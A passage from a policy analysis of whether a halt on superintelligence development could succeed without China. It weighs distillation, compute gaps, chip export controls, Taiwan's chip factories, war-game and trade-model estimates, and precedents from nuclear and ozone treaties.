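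Repeating a known result takes less computing than finding it. Cunningham estimated that the final training run takes perhaps a fifth or less of the computing that goes into a model. Much of the rest goes to experiments, many of which fail. A follower that could skip all of them would need only a fifth as much compute as the leader, which would explain nearly the whole factor of six, but in practice a follower can skip only some.

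Distillation saves compute in a different part of the process. If a laboratory's own model solves a task once in a hundred attempts, the laboratory needs about a hundred attempts for each worked solution. CAISI measured a twelvefold difference in odds between DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5. At that ratio, the stronger model would solve the same tasks about 11% of the time, so the laboratory could get a solution from it in about nine attempts. The saving is smaller on easier tasks, because the weaker model can produce its own examples. Distillation also teaches a model only what the stronger model can already do.

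Distillation can require little text. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. If the exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens, they would total about 32 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of what Alibaba used to train Qwen3. At $15 per million tokens, they would cost under $500,000. Distillation on this scale can't replace a main training run, but it can replace much of the expensive work of post-training.

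On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported. The practice is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models to build competing ones. In talks with the Americans in July, Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). One American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

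The second account fits the other evidence better. Distillation helps least with the long first stage of training, which Chinese laboratories do themselves. Savings on experiments could also explain much of the factor of six, even without distillation.

### If American laboratories stopped

Nearly all of these advantages depend on the leading country continuing to advance, which a halt would stop. Some therefore argue that because China has been a fast follower, a halt in the United States would slow China down even if it never agreed to one.

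China could still copy everything up to the point where the Americans stopped, because the last American models would still be in use and the papers would still be public. Beyond that point its progress would depend on its own resources, which, if the 16-fold estimate is right, are much smaller than its models suggest. The table shows how long China would need to build the training capacity that American laboratories had on the day of the halt.

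| Yearly growth in China's effective compute | If the real gap is 2.6-fold | If the real gap is 16-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Sixfold | 6.5 months | 19 months |
| Threefold | 11 months | 2.5 years |
| 1.5-fold | 2.4 years | 6.8 years |

Losing the leader it copies from would therefore delay China by one to about four and a half years, in addition to any fall in the growth rate. These are upper estimates, because they count the whole factor of six as copying.

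Moonshot's plans suggest how growth might be affected. The Business Times reported in November 2026, citing unnamed sources, that the company expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses overseas computing power entirely. If each release still improved on the last by as much as before, Moonshot would progress at half speed. It would fall another six months behind the United States every year, and under a halt it would take twice as long to reach any given threshold. But this is one company's expectation, and Moonshot may depend more on foreign chips than laboratories that have already moved to Huawei's.

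One reply is that China can do its own research. It employs about two-fifths of the world's top AI researchers, and other countries already follow its research. For example, the newest models from the Russian companies Sber and Yandex both use methods that Chinese laboratories published.

A better reply is that it makes little sense for a Chinese laboratory to spend heavily on finding out what works while an American one is about to show it. The fact that China follows is therefore evidence that following is cheap, but only weak evidence that China could not lead. If the Americans stopped, laboratories could advance only by exploring for themselves, and whoever succeeded would have no competitor ahead of them.

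China also has chips it could use for this. ChinaTalk estimated that training used only about 128,000 H100e in China. Six times as many, to make up for everything China had been copying, would be about 770,000 H100e, or nearly two-fifths of the chips in the country. Engineers can't easily combine chips from different makers for one large run, but experiments consist of many smaller runs, which can go on separate clusters. This would leave fewer chips for the chatbots and recommendation systems that now use them.

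A halt could also weaken China's incentive to invest in AI. Chinese companies and local governments have invested partly because they fear falling behind the United States, and Beijing's plans put more weight on spreading AI than on making it more capable. If the race ended, some of that money might go elsewhere. No Chinese model has led Epoch AI's index, so there is no record of how China behaves when it leads. A halt based on the fast-follower argument would depend heavily on an effect that nobody has observed.

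### Do the controls build up Huawei?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, thinks that export controls strengthen China's chip industry. He told lawmakers on 1 December 2026 that banning all chip sales would push China to expand its own production, according to AsiaOne's *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). He argues that Chinese companies that buy American chips come to depend on American technology, and that a ban would leave the Chinese market to Huawei. Louis-Vincent Gave, who runs the financial services company Gavekal, compared the strategy of selling chips to create dependence to a drug dealer's.

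Huang's position has become harder to defend in Washington. He resigned in November after revelations of extramarital affairs, one with a former executive accused of ties to Chinese intelligence, and Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later under pressure from Trump. This angered members of both parties, according to Reuters' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia fuels Washington fight over China’s chip access* (2026). Nvidia now says it will support some limits set by Congress and will make smaller cloud companies verify who is using its chips and where, according to *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026).

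Supporters of controls answer that Huawei's problem is supply. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) argues that foreign competition cannot take sales from a company that already sells everything it makes, and that Beijing would reserve part of the market for Chinese chips anyway. IFP also calculated how much more new AI computing power the United States would acquire than China in 2026 under different policies:

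| Policy | American advantage |
|---|---|
| No sales and no smuggling | 31-fold |
| No sales, but smugglers take 4% of American chips | About 12-fold |
| Nvidia sells China the B30A, a halved Blackwell chip, at its pre-2022 share of sales | 4-fold |
| All American chipmakers sell freely | China slightly ahead |

The second row matters most for enforcement. Because China makes so little itself, smuggling 4% of American output would remove almost two-thirds of the advantage.

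Events since then support some of the supporters' case. Beijing has limited purchases of the H200, which undermines the idea that selling chips to China makes it dependent on them. Anthropic's Dario Amodei made a similar point in January, writing that the Chinese "are determined to develop their native chip industry one way or another". But supporters also misread Beijing's behaviour. McGuire called its refusal of the H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to obtain better chips, yet Beijing restricted the better chip too. IFP also expected Huawei to make at most the equivalent of 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, or about 600,000 H100e. Epoch AI's later estimate is almost 50% higher.

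Neither side is disinterested. Huang has put the Chinese market at $50 billion, and Amodei's company competes with Chinese laboratories.

Both sides argue about who will be ahead, but a halt depends on how long China would need to reach a fixed threshold. A sale adds to China's stock at once, while a ban may speed up its chip industry for years. Suppose selling China 3 million H200s, the number McGuire used for one year, raised its stock from 2 million to 5 million H100e. Suppose also that refusing to sell them raised the yearly growth in China's effective compute from 1.5-fold to 1.6-fold, because Chinese chipmakers gained customers and experience. Five years after a refusal, China would still have little more than half the effective compute it would have had with the sales. After about 14 years it would have the same amount under either policy, and from then on it would have more under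 the refusal.

The 1.6 is invented, and nobody has measured how much the controls have sped up Chinese chipmaking. The supporters of the controls are very probably right about a five-year halt. Over twenty years, though, the comparison shows that Huang could be right even if the controls helped Huawei only slightly. A coalition would still have no good reason to supply a country that was trying to build superintelligence.

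### Delay, and what a cap would take

The number of chips China would have without the controls gives a rough estimate of the delay so far. If Chinese companies had kept their pre-2022 share of Nvidia's sales, they might now have 4.4 million of the world's 20 million H100e, rather than nearly 2 million. Under the formula for how long a holdout needs, that 2.2-fold difference means a delay of about five months if effective compute grows sixfold a year, nine months if threefold, and almost two years if 1.5-fold. The true delay could be shorter, because Chinese companies might not have been able to afford so many chips.

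Export controls have not visibly capped China's AI development. China's largest known training sites grew quickly in 2026, and each could pass the ceiling in MIRI's draft within a day. Its best models have improved every year since 2022. The new rule on remote access might slow this progress, and the bills in Congress might slow it further, but both mainly affect foreign chips, and China now makes about half of the chips it owns.

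Only the controls on chipmaking tools could do more than delay China, and only while its factories still rely on foreign machines. IFP considers these controls the best way to preserve the American advantage in the long term, and recommends banning all sales to China of the immersion lithography machines needed to make AI chips. The MATCH Act stops short of a complete cut-off. During negotiations, lawmakers replaced a ban on servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement for American permission. A coalition enforcing a halt would need to refuse that permission for years, at the expense of companies like ASML, which expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

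Export controls would also need to be steadier than they have been. The American government stopped H20 chip sales to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. In December it approved a far better chip as part of its dealings with Beijing, and it may ban that chip's successor before the end of 2026. A twenty-year halt would span five presidential elections, and any new president could trade the controls away.

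## War games and trade models: Taiwan's chip factories in a halt without China

Most of the world's advanced AI chips come from Taiwan, which Beijing claims and has not ruled out taking by force. If China stayed outside a halt, a coalition trying to hold back its AI development would need Taiwan's help, and would have to consider whether cutting China off from chips made an attack more likely. No published war game or economic model includes a halt. Existing ones suggest that a war would cost China about a tenth of its yearly output. Losing Taiwan's chip factories would slow American AI far more than Chinese AI, but would not stop either.

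### TSMC's plants in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan

TSMC is a foundry, a company that makes chips other firms design. It earns 70% of the world's foundry revenue, according to Bloomberg Economics (2026), which modelled several possible crises over Taiwan. For AI chips, TSMC makes the logic dies and uses a packaging method called CoWoS to join them to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from other suppliers.

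AI firms use most of TSMC's packaging but little of its logic capacity. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon take 80% to 85% of CoWoS supply, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). In 2024 and 2025 they used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge logic wafers, because phones, PCs and networking equipment also use them.

Taiwan's share of chip production depends on which chips are counted. Using 2024 data, Bloomberg Economics estimates that Taiwan has 62% of the world's capacity for cutting-edge logic chips and 31% for less advanced ones. WireScreen's figure of about 90% covers only leading-edge AI chips.

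TSMC is expanding abroad quickly, but few of its new plants are operating yet. Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026) and EconoTimes' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Phase in $265 Billion Expansion* (2026) give dates for the American plants.

| Plant | State of work in late 2026 | Chip generation |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona, first | In volume production since late 2024 | 4-nanometre |
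| Arizona, second | Equipment arriving; output due in the third quarter of 2027 | 3-nanometre |
| Arizona, third | Equipment due in September 2027 | 2-nanometre planned for later plants, no date |
| Arizona, fourth and fifth | Site preparation; work on the fifth began on 4 December | As above |
| Kumamoto, Japan, first | In production since late 2024 | 12- to 28-nanometre, too old for leading AI chips |
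| Kumamoto, second | Under construction | 3-nanometre planned |

The analyst Handel Jones told the New York Times that TSMC makes about 30,000 wafers a month in Arizona, compared with 250,000 to 300,000 advanced wafers in Taiwan. The Arizona output is 10% to 12% of TSMC's supply, according to *紐時：輝達、蘋果仍仰賴台製晶片* (2026), a summary of the article by the Taiwanese broadcaster SETN. Taiwanese rules also keep TSMC's foreign plants at least one generation behind those at home.

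Arizona could matter more for AI than Jones's percentage suggests. If half of each wafer's area ended up in working chips, as assumed earlier for SMIC, 30,000 wafers a month would yield the logic for about 15 million H100s a year, around two-thirds of Nvidia's 2026 output in H100e. But Apple and other customers would have to give up their wafers. TSMC also still sends Arizona's chips back to Taiwan for packaging, so for now the United States can print advanced AI chips in large numbers but can't finish many of them. Chen (2026) reports in *Amkor alone cheers 10-year TSMC packaging deal in Arizona* that TSMC and the American firm Amkor signed a ten-year agreement in June to expand packaging in Arizona.

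### What a halt would ask of Taiwan

Denying chips to China works only if Taiwan helps. The United States has barred TSMC from selling advanced chips to China since 2022, and AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* places the company in the American sphere of influence because it depends on American and allied equipment. Taiwan has also put Huawei and SMIC on its export-control list. Huawei still obtained almost 3 million TSMC dies, so a coalition would need Taiwanese officials to check who was behind each order.

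A halt that also limited the production of AI chips would cost Taiwan money during a boom. Apricitas Economics reports that Taiwan's statistics agency expected the economy to grow nearly 8% in 2026. Focus Taiwan's *Economists see AI boom sustaining Taiwan growth, urge diversification* (2026) reports that economists at the October meetings of the IMF and World Bank attributed the island's growth to demand for AI chips and urged it to diversify.

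Epoch AI's component data allow a rough estimate of the loss. The four American designers spent $52 billion on chip components in 2025. Probably about $30 billion of that went to memory, which TSMC doesn't make. The remaining $20 billion or so is about a sixth of TSMC's revenue for the year. The share has probably grown since, and the estimate leaves out the Taiwanese firms that assemble servers. But a halt would still allow people to use existing AI, so some demand for chips would remain. Taiwan would suffer a serious recession in one industry, but TSMC would not close.

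It is harder to judge how a halt would affect Taiwan's protection. Writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, Sherry Hsiao argues in *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* that the contest has raised the island's importance to Washington more than to Beijing. Nvidia's newest platform alone relies on 150 Taiwanese suppliers. If Hsiao is right, ending the race would weaken Washington's reason to defend Taiwan but not remove it, since American phone, car and computer makers would still need Taiwanese chips.

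Dependence on those chips may also make Washington less willing to fight. RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability*, an exercise on Taiwan's dominance in chips, found that the United States would generally have no good options after either a peaceful or a contested unification. Supporting Taiwanese resistance could bring economic turbulence that American voters would not tolerate for long. If the United States depended less on Taiwan's chips, it would have less reason to defend the island, but defending it would also do less harm to the American economy.

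### Could China use captured factories?

An invader who took TSMC's buildings intact would still need ASML's lithography machines, Japanese light-sensitive coatings and foreign design software. Pham and Scholten (2026) argue in *The Chain of Peace* that this dependence makes an invasion for chips self-defeating. If TSMC could run on Taiwanese inputs alone, they write, the incentives would favour an attack, because China could seize the plants and jump to the technological frontier.

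Taiwan's chip factories might not survive a war. Bloomberg Economics notes that many of Taiwan's military targets are near its industrial centres, that cyberattacks could cut power and water to the plants, and that engineers might not want to work under siege. Washington might also extend its export controls to a Taiwan under Chinese rule.

Even if China got some captured lines running, they would not relieve its shortage of memory, which limits Huawei's output more than logic does today. Better logic would help more by 2028, when Epoch AI expects Nvidia to get nine times as much computing as Huawei from each gigabyte of HBM. If captured factories closed that gap, Huawei's yearly output would rise from 1 million H100e to 9 million. On the assumptions used for China's own chip supply, China would then close a thousandfold gap in just under nine years instead of 14. The gain would be at most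 about five years, because part of Nvidia's advantage comes from its designs and the machines would degrade without ASML's parts and engineers.

### Epoch AI's trade model

Daniel Carey of Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that China is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply shocks as the United States. He traced chips through input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other, and used the tables to model a Taiwan shock and a trade decoupling.

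Such tables capture indirect dependence. Suppose a carmaker spends 2 cents of each dollar of output on chips and 10 cents on electronic modules, whose makers spend 20 cents of each dollar on chips. The carmaker's exposure is 2 cents plus a tenth of 20, or 4 cents, twice what its own chip purchases suggest. For a whole economy, economists carry this through every further step at once with

e = s(I − A)⁻¹

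Here A is the table of purchases per dollar of output, s lists each industry's direct spending on chips, I is the identity matrix and e gives each industry's total exposure. Weighting e by industry size gives a figure for the country. China probably scores higher because it has more manufacturing, and much of what it manufactures contains chips.

In Bloomberg Economics' blockade scenario, China loses 8.9% of GDP and the United States 3.2%, a similar ratio of 2.8. This is only partial confirmation, because Bloomberg also relies on input-output tables and its scenario includes tariffs and a financial shock. The ratio falls to 1.7 in Bloomberg's war scenario. Oxford Economics' *Measuring cross-country exposure to China-Taiwan tensions* ranked technologically advanced economies and Taiwan's neighbours as the most exposed, but its index covers the wider effects of tension as well as chips.

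The method has some well-known weaknesses:

- It assumes fixed recipes, so firms can't switch suppliers, redesign products or save scarce chips for their most valuable uses.
- It measures spending, but a car that lacks a one-dollar chip is unfinished, so a low share of cost can hide total dependence.
- Most tables are several years old, and many combine chips with other electronics. *Vulnerabilities in the semiconductor supply chain*, an OECD paper, uses newer tables that separate the two, but a car's cheap controller and an AI processor still count as the same product.

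For a halt, the ratio of 2.7 measures bargaining power only if the coalition is willing to withhold ordinary chips, because denying China AI processors alone would leave its phone and car factories running. The export rules in MIRI's draft treaty cover many ordinary chips as well as AI processors.

China could retaliate. According to Ruberry (2026), *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China*, American chipmakers buy more than 5% of their equipment and materials from China, which has about 90% of the rare earths that chipmaking needs. A ratio based on chips alone therefore overstates the coalition's advantage in a long trade war.

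### CSIS's invasion and blockade games

The Washington think tank CSIS has run the best-known public war games on Taiwan. For *The First Battle of the Next War*, published in January 2023, teams of experts played a Chinese amphibious invasion 24 times. According to Vermilion China's *CSIS Wargame Analysis*, the game was set in 2026, each turn covered three and a half days, and most games covered three to four simulated weeks. The designers based the combat rules partly on past military operations and partly on data about how often weapons hit their targets.

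In most runs of the war game, the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the Chinese invasion, but they lost dozens of ships, hundreds of aircraft and tens of thousands of troops. China also lost heavily, and the fighting devastated Taiwan's economy.

CSIS's *Lights Out?* (July 2025) describes 26 war games of a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, each lasting up to 20 weeks. In some, the Chinese coast guard only stopped and searched ships. In others, China fired missiles at American and Japanese bases. Players on both sides were reluctant to escalate but did so, according to Overt Defense's *What If China Blockaded of Taiwan?* (2025), and at the higher levels of escalation the United States lost hundreds of aircraft and dozens of warships. CSIS concluded that a blockade would not be a cheap or safe option for Beijing.

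The blockade games are more informative about chips, because Taiwan depends on imported energy and China could stop TSMC without attacking its factories. *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan's electricity, war game warns* (Defense News, 2025) reports that Taiwan's electricity could fall to 20% of its normal level, at which point all manufacturing would stop, including chip production.

Both series of games start with China already attacking, so they can't show how likely an attack is or whether a chip embargo would provoke one. Their outcomes also depend heavily on American intervention. Bloomberg Economics expects China would probably overwhelm Taiwan quickly without it. The games' relevance to a halt therefore depends on whether the United States would still fight for Taiwan if it no longer needed the island to win an AI race, which CSIS did not test.

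### What a conflict would cost

Bloomberg Economics puts the cost of a war at $10.6 trillion in the first year, more than the pandemic or the 2007–09 financial crisis.

| Change in GDP, first year | World | China | United States | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War between the US and China | −9.6% | −11% | −6.6% | −40% |
| Blockade lasting a year | −5.3% | −8.9% | −3.2% | −12.5% |
| Higher tensions without a crisis | −0.2% | −0.6% | −0.2% | Not given |

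The estimates combine lost chips, lost trade and a financial shock. The model assumes that factory output falls in line with chip supply, so a blockade cuts production of advanced electronics by 60%. In the war scenario, the United States and China stop all trade with each other. The 40% figure for Taiwan is an assumption based on other modern wars, not a result of the model.

Bloomberg's earlier estimate, from 2024, was $10 trillion, according to The Columbian's *Xi, Biden and the $10 Trillion Cost of War Over Taiwan*. The newer estimate is close to it partly because the method hardly changed. The newer estimate may be too low for the United States, since it leaves out Chinese minerals and magnets and may understate how far AI shares would fall. It could be too high if firms had stockpiled chips. A halt would change the share-price part of the calculation, because AI shares would probably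 have fallen before any war began.

Losing 11% of GDP would cost China more than $2 trillion, over forty times its largest chip fund. Beijing would be very unlikely to accept that loss for factories it might not be able to run. It might accept it for unification, and the disagreement about a halt is about how much chips affect that decision.

### Would excluding China make an attack more likely?

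The argument that it would is based on the political scientist Dale Copeland's trade-expectation theory, which Pham and Scholten summarise. On this view, trade keeps the peace only while leaders expect it to continue. A state that depends heavily on trade and expects to lose it has less to gain from peace and may attack. The usual example is Japan, which seized the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies a few months after the American oil embargo of 1941.

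A halt that excluded China would give Beijing reason to expect a technological cut-off lasting decades. Beijing would then gain less from peace, and seizing Taiwan would still be possible.

Pham and Scholten reply that an invader can capture and run an oil field but not a modern chip plant. Their argument supports a short halt but is weaker for a long one, for two reasons. The threat to withhold tools and materials restrains a country only while it still receives some of them, so a coalition that cut off everything at once would lose that threat. China is also learning to make its own lithography machines, and if it succeeds in the 2030s, captured plants would be worth more to it than they would be now. Pham and Scholten don't discuss a halt, and these points are inferences from their theory.

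Hsiao argues that chips don't affect Beijing's goal of unification. China's leaders wanted it long before large language models existed, and Xi has tied his legacy to it. Chinese regulators are also considering a ban on local firms such as Huawei and Alibaba using foreign foundries, including TSMC. Hsiao argues that Beijing would not be trying to do without Taiwan's factories if it wanted the island for them. Bloomberg Economics also thinks the most likely trigger for war is political, namely a belief in Beijing that Taiwan is about to declare independence. The United States has cut China off from TSMC's best AI chips since 2022 without provoking an attack, although some chips still reached China.

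Hsiao explains why Beijing wants Taiwan, while Copeland's theory concerns when a state decides that waiting has become too damaging. The forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* addresses timing directly, arguing that developments in AI could change whether and when China invades, and that an invasion for other reasons could change the course of AI.

A halt would also weaken one of China's motives for attacking Taiwan. While American laboratories are advancing quickly, China could slow them greatly by stopping production at TSMC, even if it gained no chips itself. If those laboratories had already halted their work, China would gain much less from an attack.

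A chip embargo would probably raise the risk only a little beyond its level under existing controls. The coalition's treatment of Taiwan could matter more. A treaty that gave Taiwan a seat, or an American defence guarantee in return for its cooperation, could look to Beijing like a step towards independence. MIRI's model, in which Taiwan accepts inspections without becoming a party, avoids much of that danger. But Taiwan would bear the burden without a promise of protection, and its government might reasonably refuse.

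### What each side would lose with the factories

If Taiwan's plants stopped, American computing power would almost stop growing. South Korea and the United States made about 9% of leading-edge AI chips in 2025. If their plants could make only a tenth of Nvidia's 2026 output, they would make about 2 million H100e a year. The United States may have around 30 million by the end of 2026, and a tenth of those might fail each year, so the new chips would not replace the losses. Colossus 2 would then need about 12 years to reach the threshold used for comparing states, instead of 4.3. Arizona's plants could shorten that considerably once they had enough packaging capacity, if the government gave AI chips priority over phones.

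China would lose much less, because a coalition enforcing a chip embargo would already have cut off most of its Taiwanese chips. China's own factories would keep running, though with fewer foreign materials. Bloomberg Economics assumes a war would leave Chinese manufacturers about 30% short of chips. If Huawei's output fell from 1 million H100e a year to 700,000, China would need less than a year longer to close the thousandfold gap.

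Without Taiwan's chip factories, the United States and other members of a halt could not quickly rebuild their lead if they left the treaty because China was getting close. Losing the factories would not slow frontier research during the halt, because members would already have stopped it.

Chips already installed would keep running if the factories stopped. If China got no new chips from anywhere and lost a tenth of its stock every year, it would still have about 700,000 H100e after ten years, enough for more than 6,000 runs a year at MIRI's training ceiling. Its algorithms would also keep improving. If they improved 1.5-fold a year, China's effective compute would grow by 35% a year despite the chip losses.

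## Past treaties: what happened when a major power stayed out

If denying China chips only delays it, a coalition without China's consent must either accept its refusal or use force. Governments faced this choice with three earlier treaties, which took effect while some states capable of the banned activities stayed out. All three survived, but neither nuclear treaty stopped outsiders from doing what it banned.

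| Treaty | Took effect | Capable outsiders | What the outsiders did | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | October 1963 | China, France | China tested a bomb in the open air a year later | Neither has ever joined |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | March 1970 | India, Pakistan, Israel; China and France until 1992 | India tested a device after four years | 191 members; nine states have nuclear weapons |
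| Montreal Protocol | January 1989 | China, India | Both went on making ozone-destroying chemicals | China joined in 1991, India in 1992 |

### The test ban and China's bomb

In the summer of 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because Moscow would not accept inspectors. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records that on 15 July Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev withdrew even his earlier offer of two or three inspections. The talks then turned to a narrower ban that each side could check from a distance.

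China and France refused to sign the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned all nuclear tests except those underground. France went on testing above ground until 1974 and China until 1980, when it stopped without joining. The treaty still achieved most of its public purpose, which was to reduce radioactive fallout, because fallout adds up and the two countries tested far less than the superpowers had. Members also gave up little. The United States carried out more underground tests after 1963 than it had carried out tests of any kind before. Members of a superintelligence halt would have no similar way to continue their work.

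President John F. Kennedy wanted the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty mainly to stop or delay a Chinese bomb. That January he told his advisers that a ban without China would not mean much, and in June he told the British prime minister that the United States would have to resume testing once China tested. Yet the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, and the United States stayed in it after China exploded its first bomb on 16 October 1964. The United States could still test underground, and its arsenal was far larger than anything China could build for years.

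### The strike that Washington considered

Kennedy's officials had meanwhile looked for ways to stop China's nuclear program by force. Burr and Richelson (2001), in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964*, published many of their papers. In January 1963 the diplomat Averell Harriman wrote to Kennedy that cooperation with Moscow might "compel China to stop nuclear development". In April the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent the defense secretary a study of possible measures, from diplomatic pressure to nuclear attacks on Chinese weapons plants. They thought joint action with the Soviet Union had the best chance, but saw "no guarantee" that even force would make China accept a test ban. In May the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, raised the subject with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, who was not interested. The Soviet government was more worried about an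 American plan to share nuclear forces with West Germany and other allies.

At a White House meeting on 21 June, William Foster, head of the arms control agency, said that if the superpowers worked together they could handle China, even if it took "an accidental drop on their facilities". The government's official history omitted those words when it first printed the record, according to the National Security Archive's *The possibility of an accidental drop on Chinese nuclear facilities* (2014). In July Kennedy told Harriman to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev refused to single China out, and predicted that a nuclear China would become more restrained. Historians still disagree about whether Kennedy had a strike in mind, but in September he discussed one with Chiang Ching-kuo, Taiwan's security chief, who proposed a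 commando raid. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could fly to the nuclear site at Baotou without being shot down.

Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, made the most careful case against a strike on China's nuclear facilities in April 1964. In *The Bases for Direct Action Against Chinese Communist Nuclear Facilities*, the memo that sent Johnson's study to Bundy, Rostow (1964) called it the broad consensus of the agencies he had consulted. Johnson expected a successful attack to delay China by perhaps four or five years. China would then rebuild, probably underground and behind better air defences, and might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. American officials could not be sure they knew where all the plants were. Johnson also did not think a small Chinese arsenal was dangerous enough to justify such risks. Burr (2014), in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program,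 1960-1964 Part II*, thinks the study may have ended serious interest in a strike without Soviet help.

Johnson was right to worry about the intelligence. The administration had begun a huge effort to watch the programme with satellites and Taiwanese-piloted spy planes, as Burr and Richelson's *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* recounts. Analysts still concluded that the first bomb would use plutonium from a reactor at Baotou, but it used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou that they thought was unfinished. The raid Kennedy and Chiang discussed would therefore probably not have prevented the test. In late August 1964 the CIA expected no test before the end of the year, but China tested seven weeks later.

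On 15 September the president's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked American attack but agreed to approach Moscow again. Bundy met Dobrynin later that month and found that he already took a Chinese bomb for granted. The two superpowers each considered force at some point, but never at the same time. Five years later, during border clashes with China, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to an attack on Chinese nuclear sites, and Washington opposed the idea.

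A government that accepted MIRI's view of superintelligence could not argue, as Johnson did, that the danger was tolerable. But his other objections have become stronger. China had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with in 1964 and now has at least 600.

### Why the Non-Proliferation Treaty outlived its holdouts

China's nuclear weapons program made Washington keener on a treaty to stop other countries from getting the bomb. In December 1963 the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, told his Canadian counterpart that American interest in such an agreement was 95% because of China. According to Burr, he added that the United States could "probably" not ratify a treaty that China stayed out of. But the Senate approved the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, by 83 votes to 15, even though China and France had not joined.

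The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let states that had tested a weapon before 1967 keep their arsenals, while other members promised not to acquire any. When China and France joined in 1992, they did so as recognised nuclear powers and gave up very little. France had said from the start that it would behave like a member. China had denounced the treaty as discriminatory, and is widely reported to have given Pakistan a bomb design in the early 1980s.

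India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India's 1974 test used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and the main exporters responded by agreeing on common rules for nuclear sales. Pakistan tested in 1998. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons. North Korea joined the treaty, developed nuclear technology while a member, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006.

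Even so, the result was much better than many had feared. In 1963 Kennedy spoke of a world in the 1970s with 15 to 25 nuclear powers, and today there are nine. Several things kept the members in:

- Each additional arsenal made the world more dangerous but left most members about as safe as before. Brazil gained from Argentina's restraint whatever India did.
- American protection reassured states such as Japan and West Germany, which could have built bombs quickly.
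- Members could get help with nuclear power, and outsiders eventually found it harder to buy.
- The strongest members kept their own weapons, so no nuclear power had to trust a holdout's restraint.

The United States could accept a Chinese bomb because it had thousands of its own, but in a halt it would have given up building superintelligence. Rusk's mistaken forecast is therefore only weak evidence that today's Senate would accept a halt without China. It does suggest that politicians exaggerate how much they need a holdout's signature, at least while they are bargaining for it.

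If China refused to join, a halt might survive as an organisation, with members still sending inspectors and paying dues, but its purpose would be harder to achieve. According to a note to the draft treaty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the NPT has limited the number of nuclear states, but a single superintelligence built by a non-member would be as dangerous as a mass nuclear exchange.

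India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons after the NPT took effect, an average of one every 14 years. If a halt failed at that rate, with the risk spread evenly over time, the chance of avoiding a breach would be about 70% over five years and e^(−20/14), or about 24%, over 20 years. Four cases are too few to give a reliable rate, and building superintelligence may be much harder or much easier than building a bomb. But a record that looks successful for the NPT would be poor for a treaty that had to prevent every breach.

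### The Montreal Protocol: trade bans and a fund

The Montreal Protocol is the most encouraging of the three cases, because its main holdouts joined before they had done much harm. It phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then used in refrigerators, aerosols and foams. Rich countries had made most of these chemicals. China and India were just beginning to buy refrigerators in large numbers, and did not want to pay more for substitutes to fix a problem that others had caused.

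| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| January 1989 | The protocol takes effect, with ten extra years for developing members to comply |
| January 1990 | Members stop importing CFCs from non-members |
| June 1990 | Members agree on a fund of $160 million for 1991–93, with up to $80 million more if China and India join |
| June 1991 | China joins |
| June 1992 | India joins |
| January 1993 | Members stop exporting CFCs to non-members |
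| 1999 | The fund agrees to pay China $150 million and India $82 million to close their CFC plants over the following decade |

A simple condition explains why this worked. Let *c* be what compliance costs a state, *f* what the fund pays it, *M* the trade it would lose if every other country shut it out, and *s* the members' share of that trade. Joining pays when

sM + f > c

The Montreal Protocol's fund promised to cover the extra cost of phasing out CFCs, so joining cost countries little and even a modest trade threat was enough to bring them in. As more countries joined, those still outside stood to lose more trade. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined.

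In a halt, *c* would include everything a government hoped to gain from superintelligence. China received $150 million to close its CFC plants, which is about a three-hundredth of the size of its largest chip fund. The trade threat would be weaker too. The United States already withholds its best AI chips from China, so a coalition would have to threaten ordinary trade, at great cost to its own members. Chemical companies had also developed substitutes for CFCs, whereas existing and narrow AI would only partly replace what a halt forbids.

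China's later record as a member is also a warning. After 2012, some factories there secretly began making CFC-11, one of the banned chemicals. Emissions of it from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–17 than in 2008–12. Scientists detected the rise in air samples, traced it to the region and published their findings, and emissions then fell. The delay of several years was tolerable because ozone damage builds up slowly, but a single secret training run could do its harm before anyone published a measurement.

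### Enforcement by force in MIRI's draft

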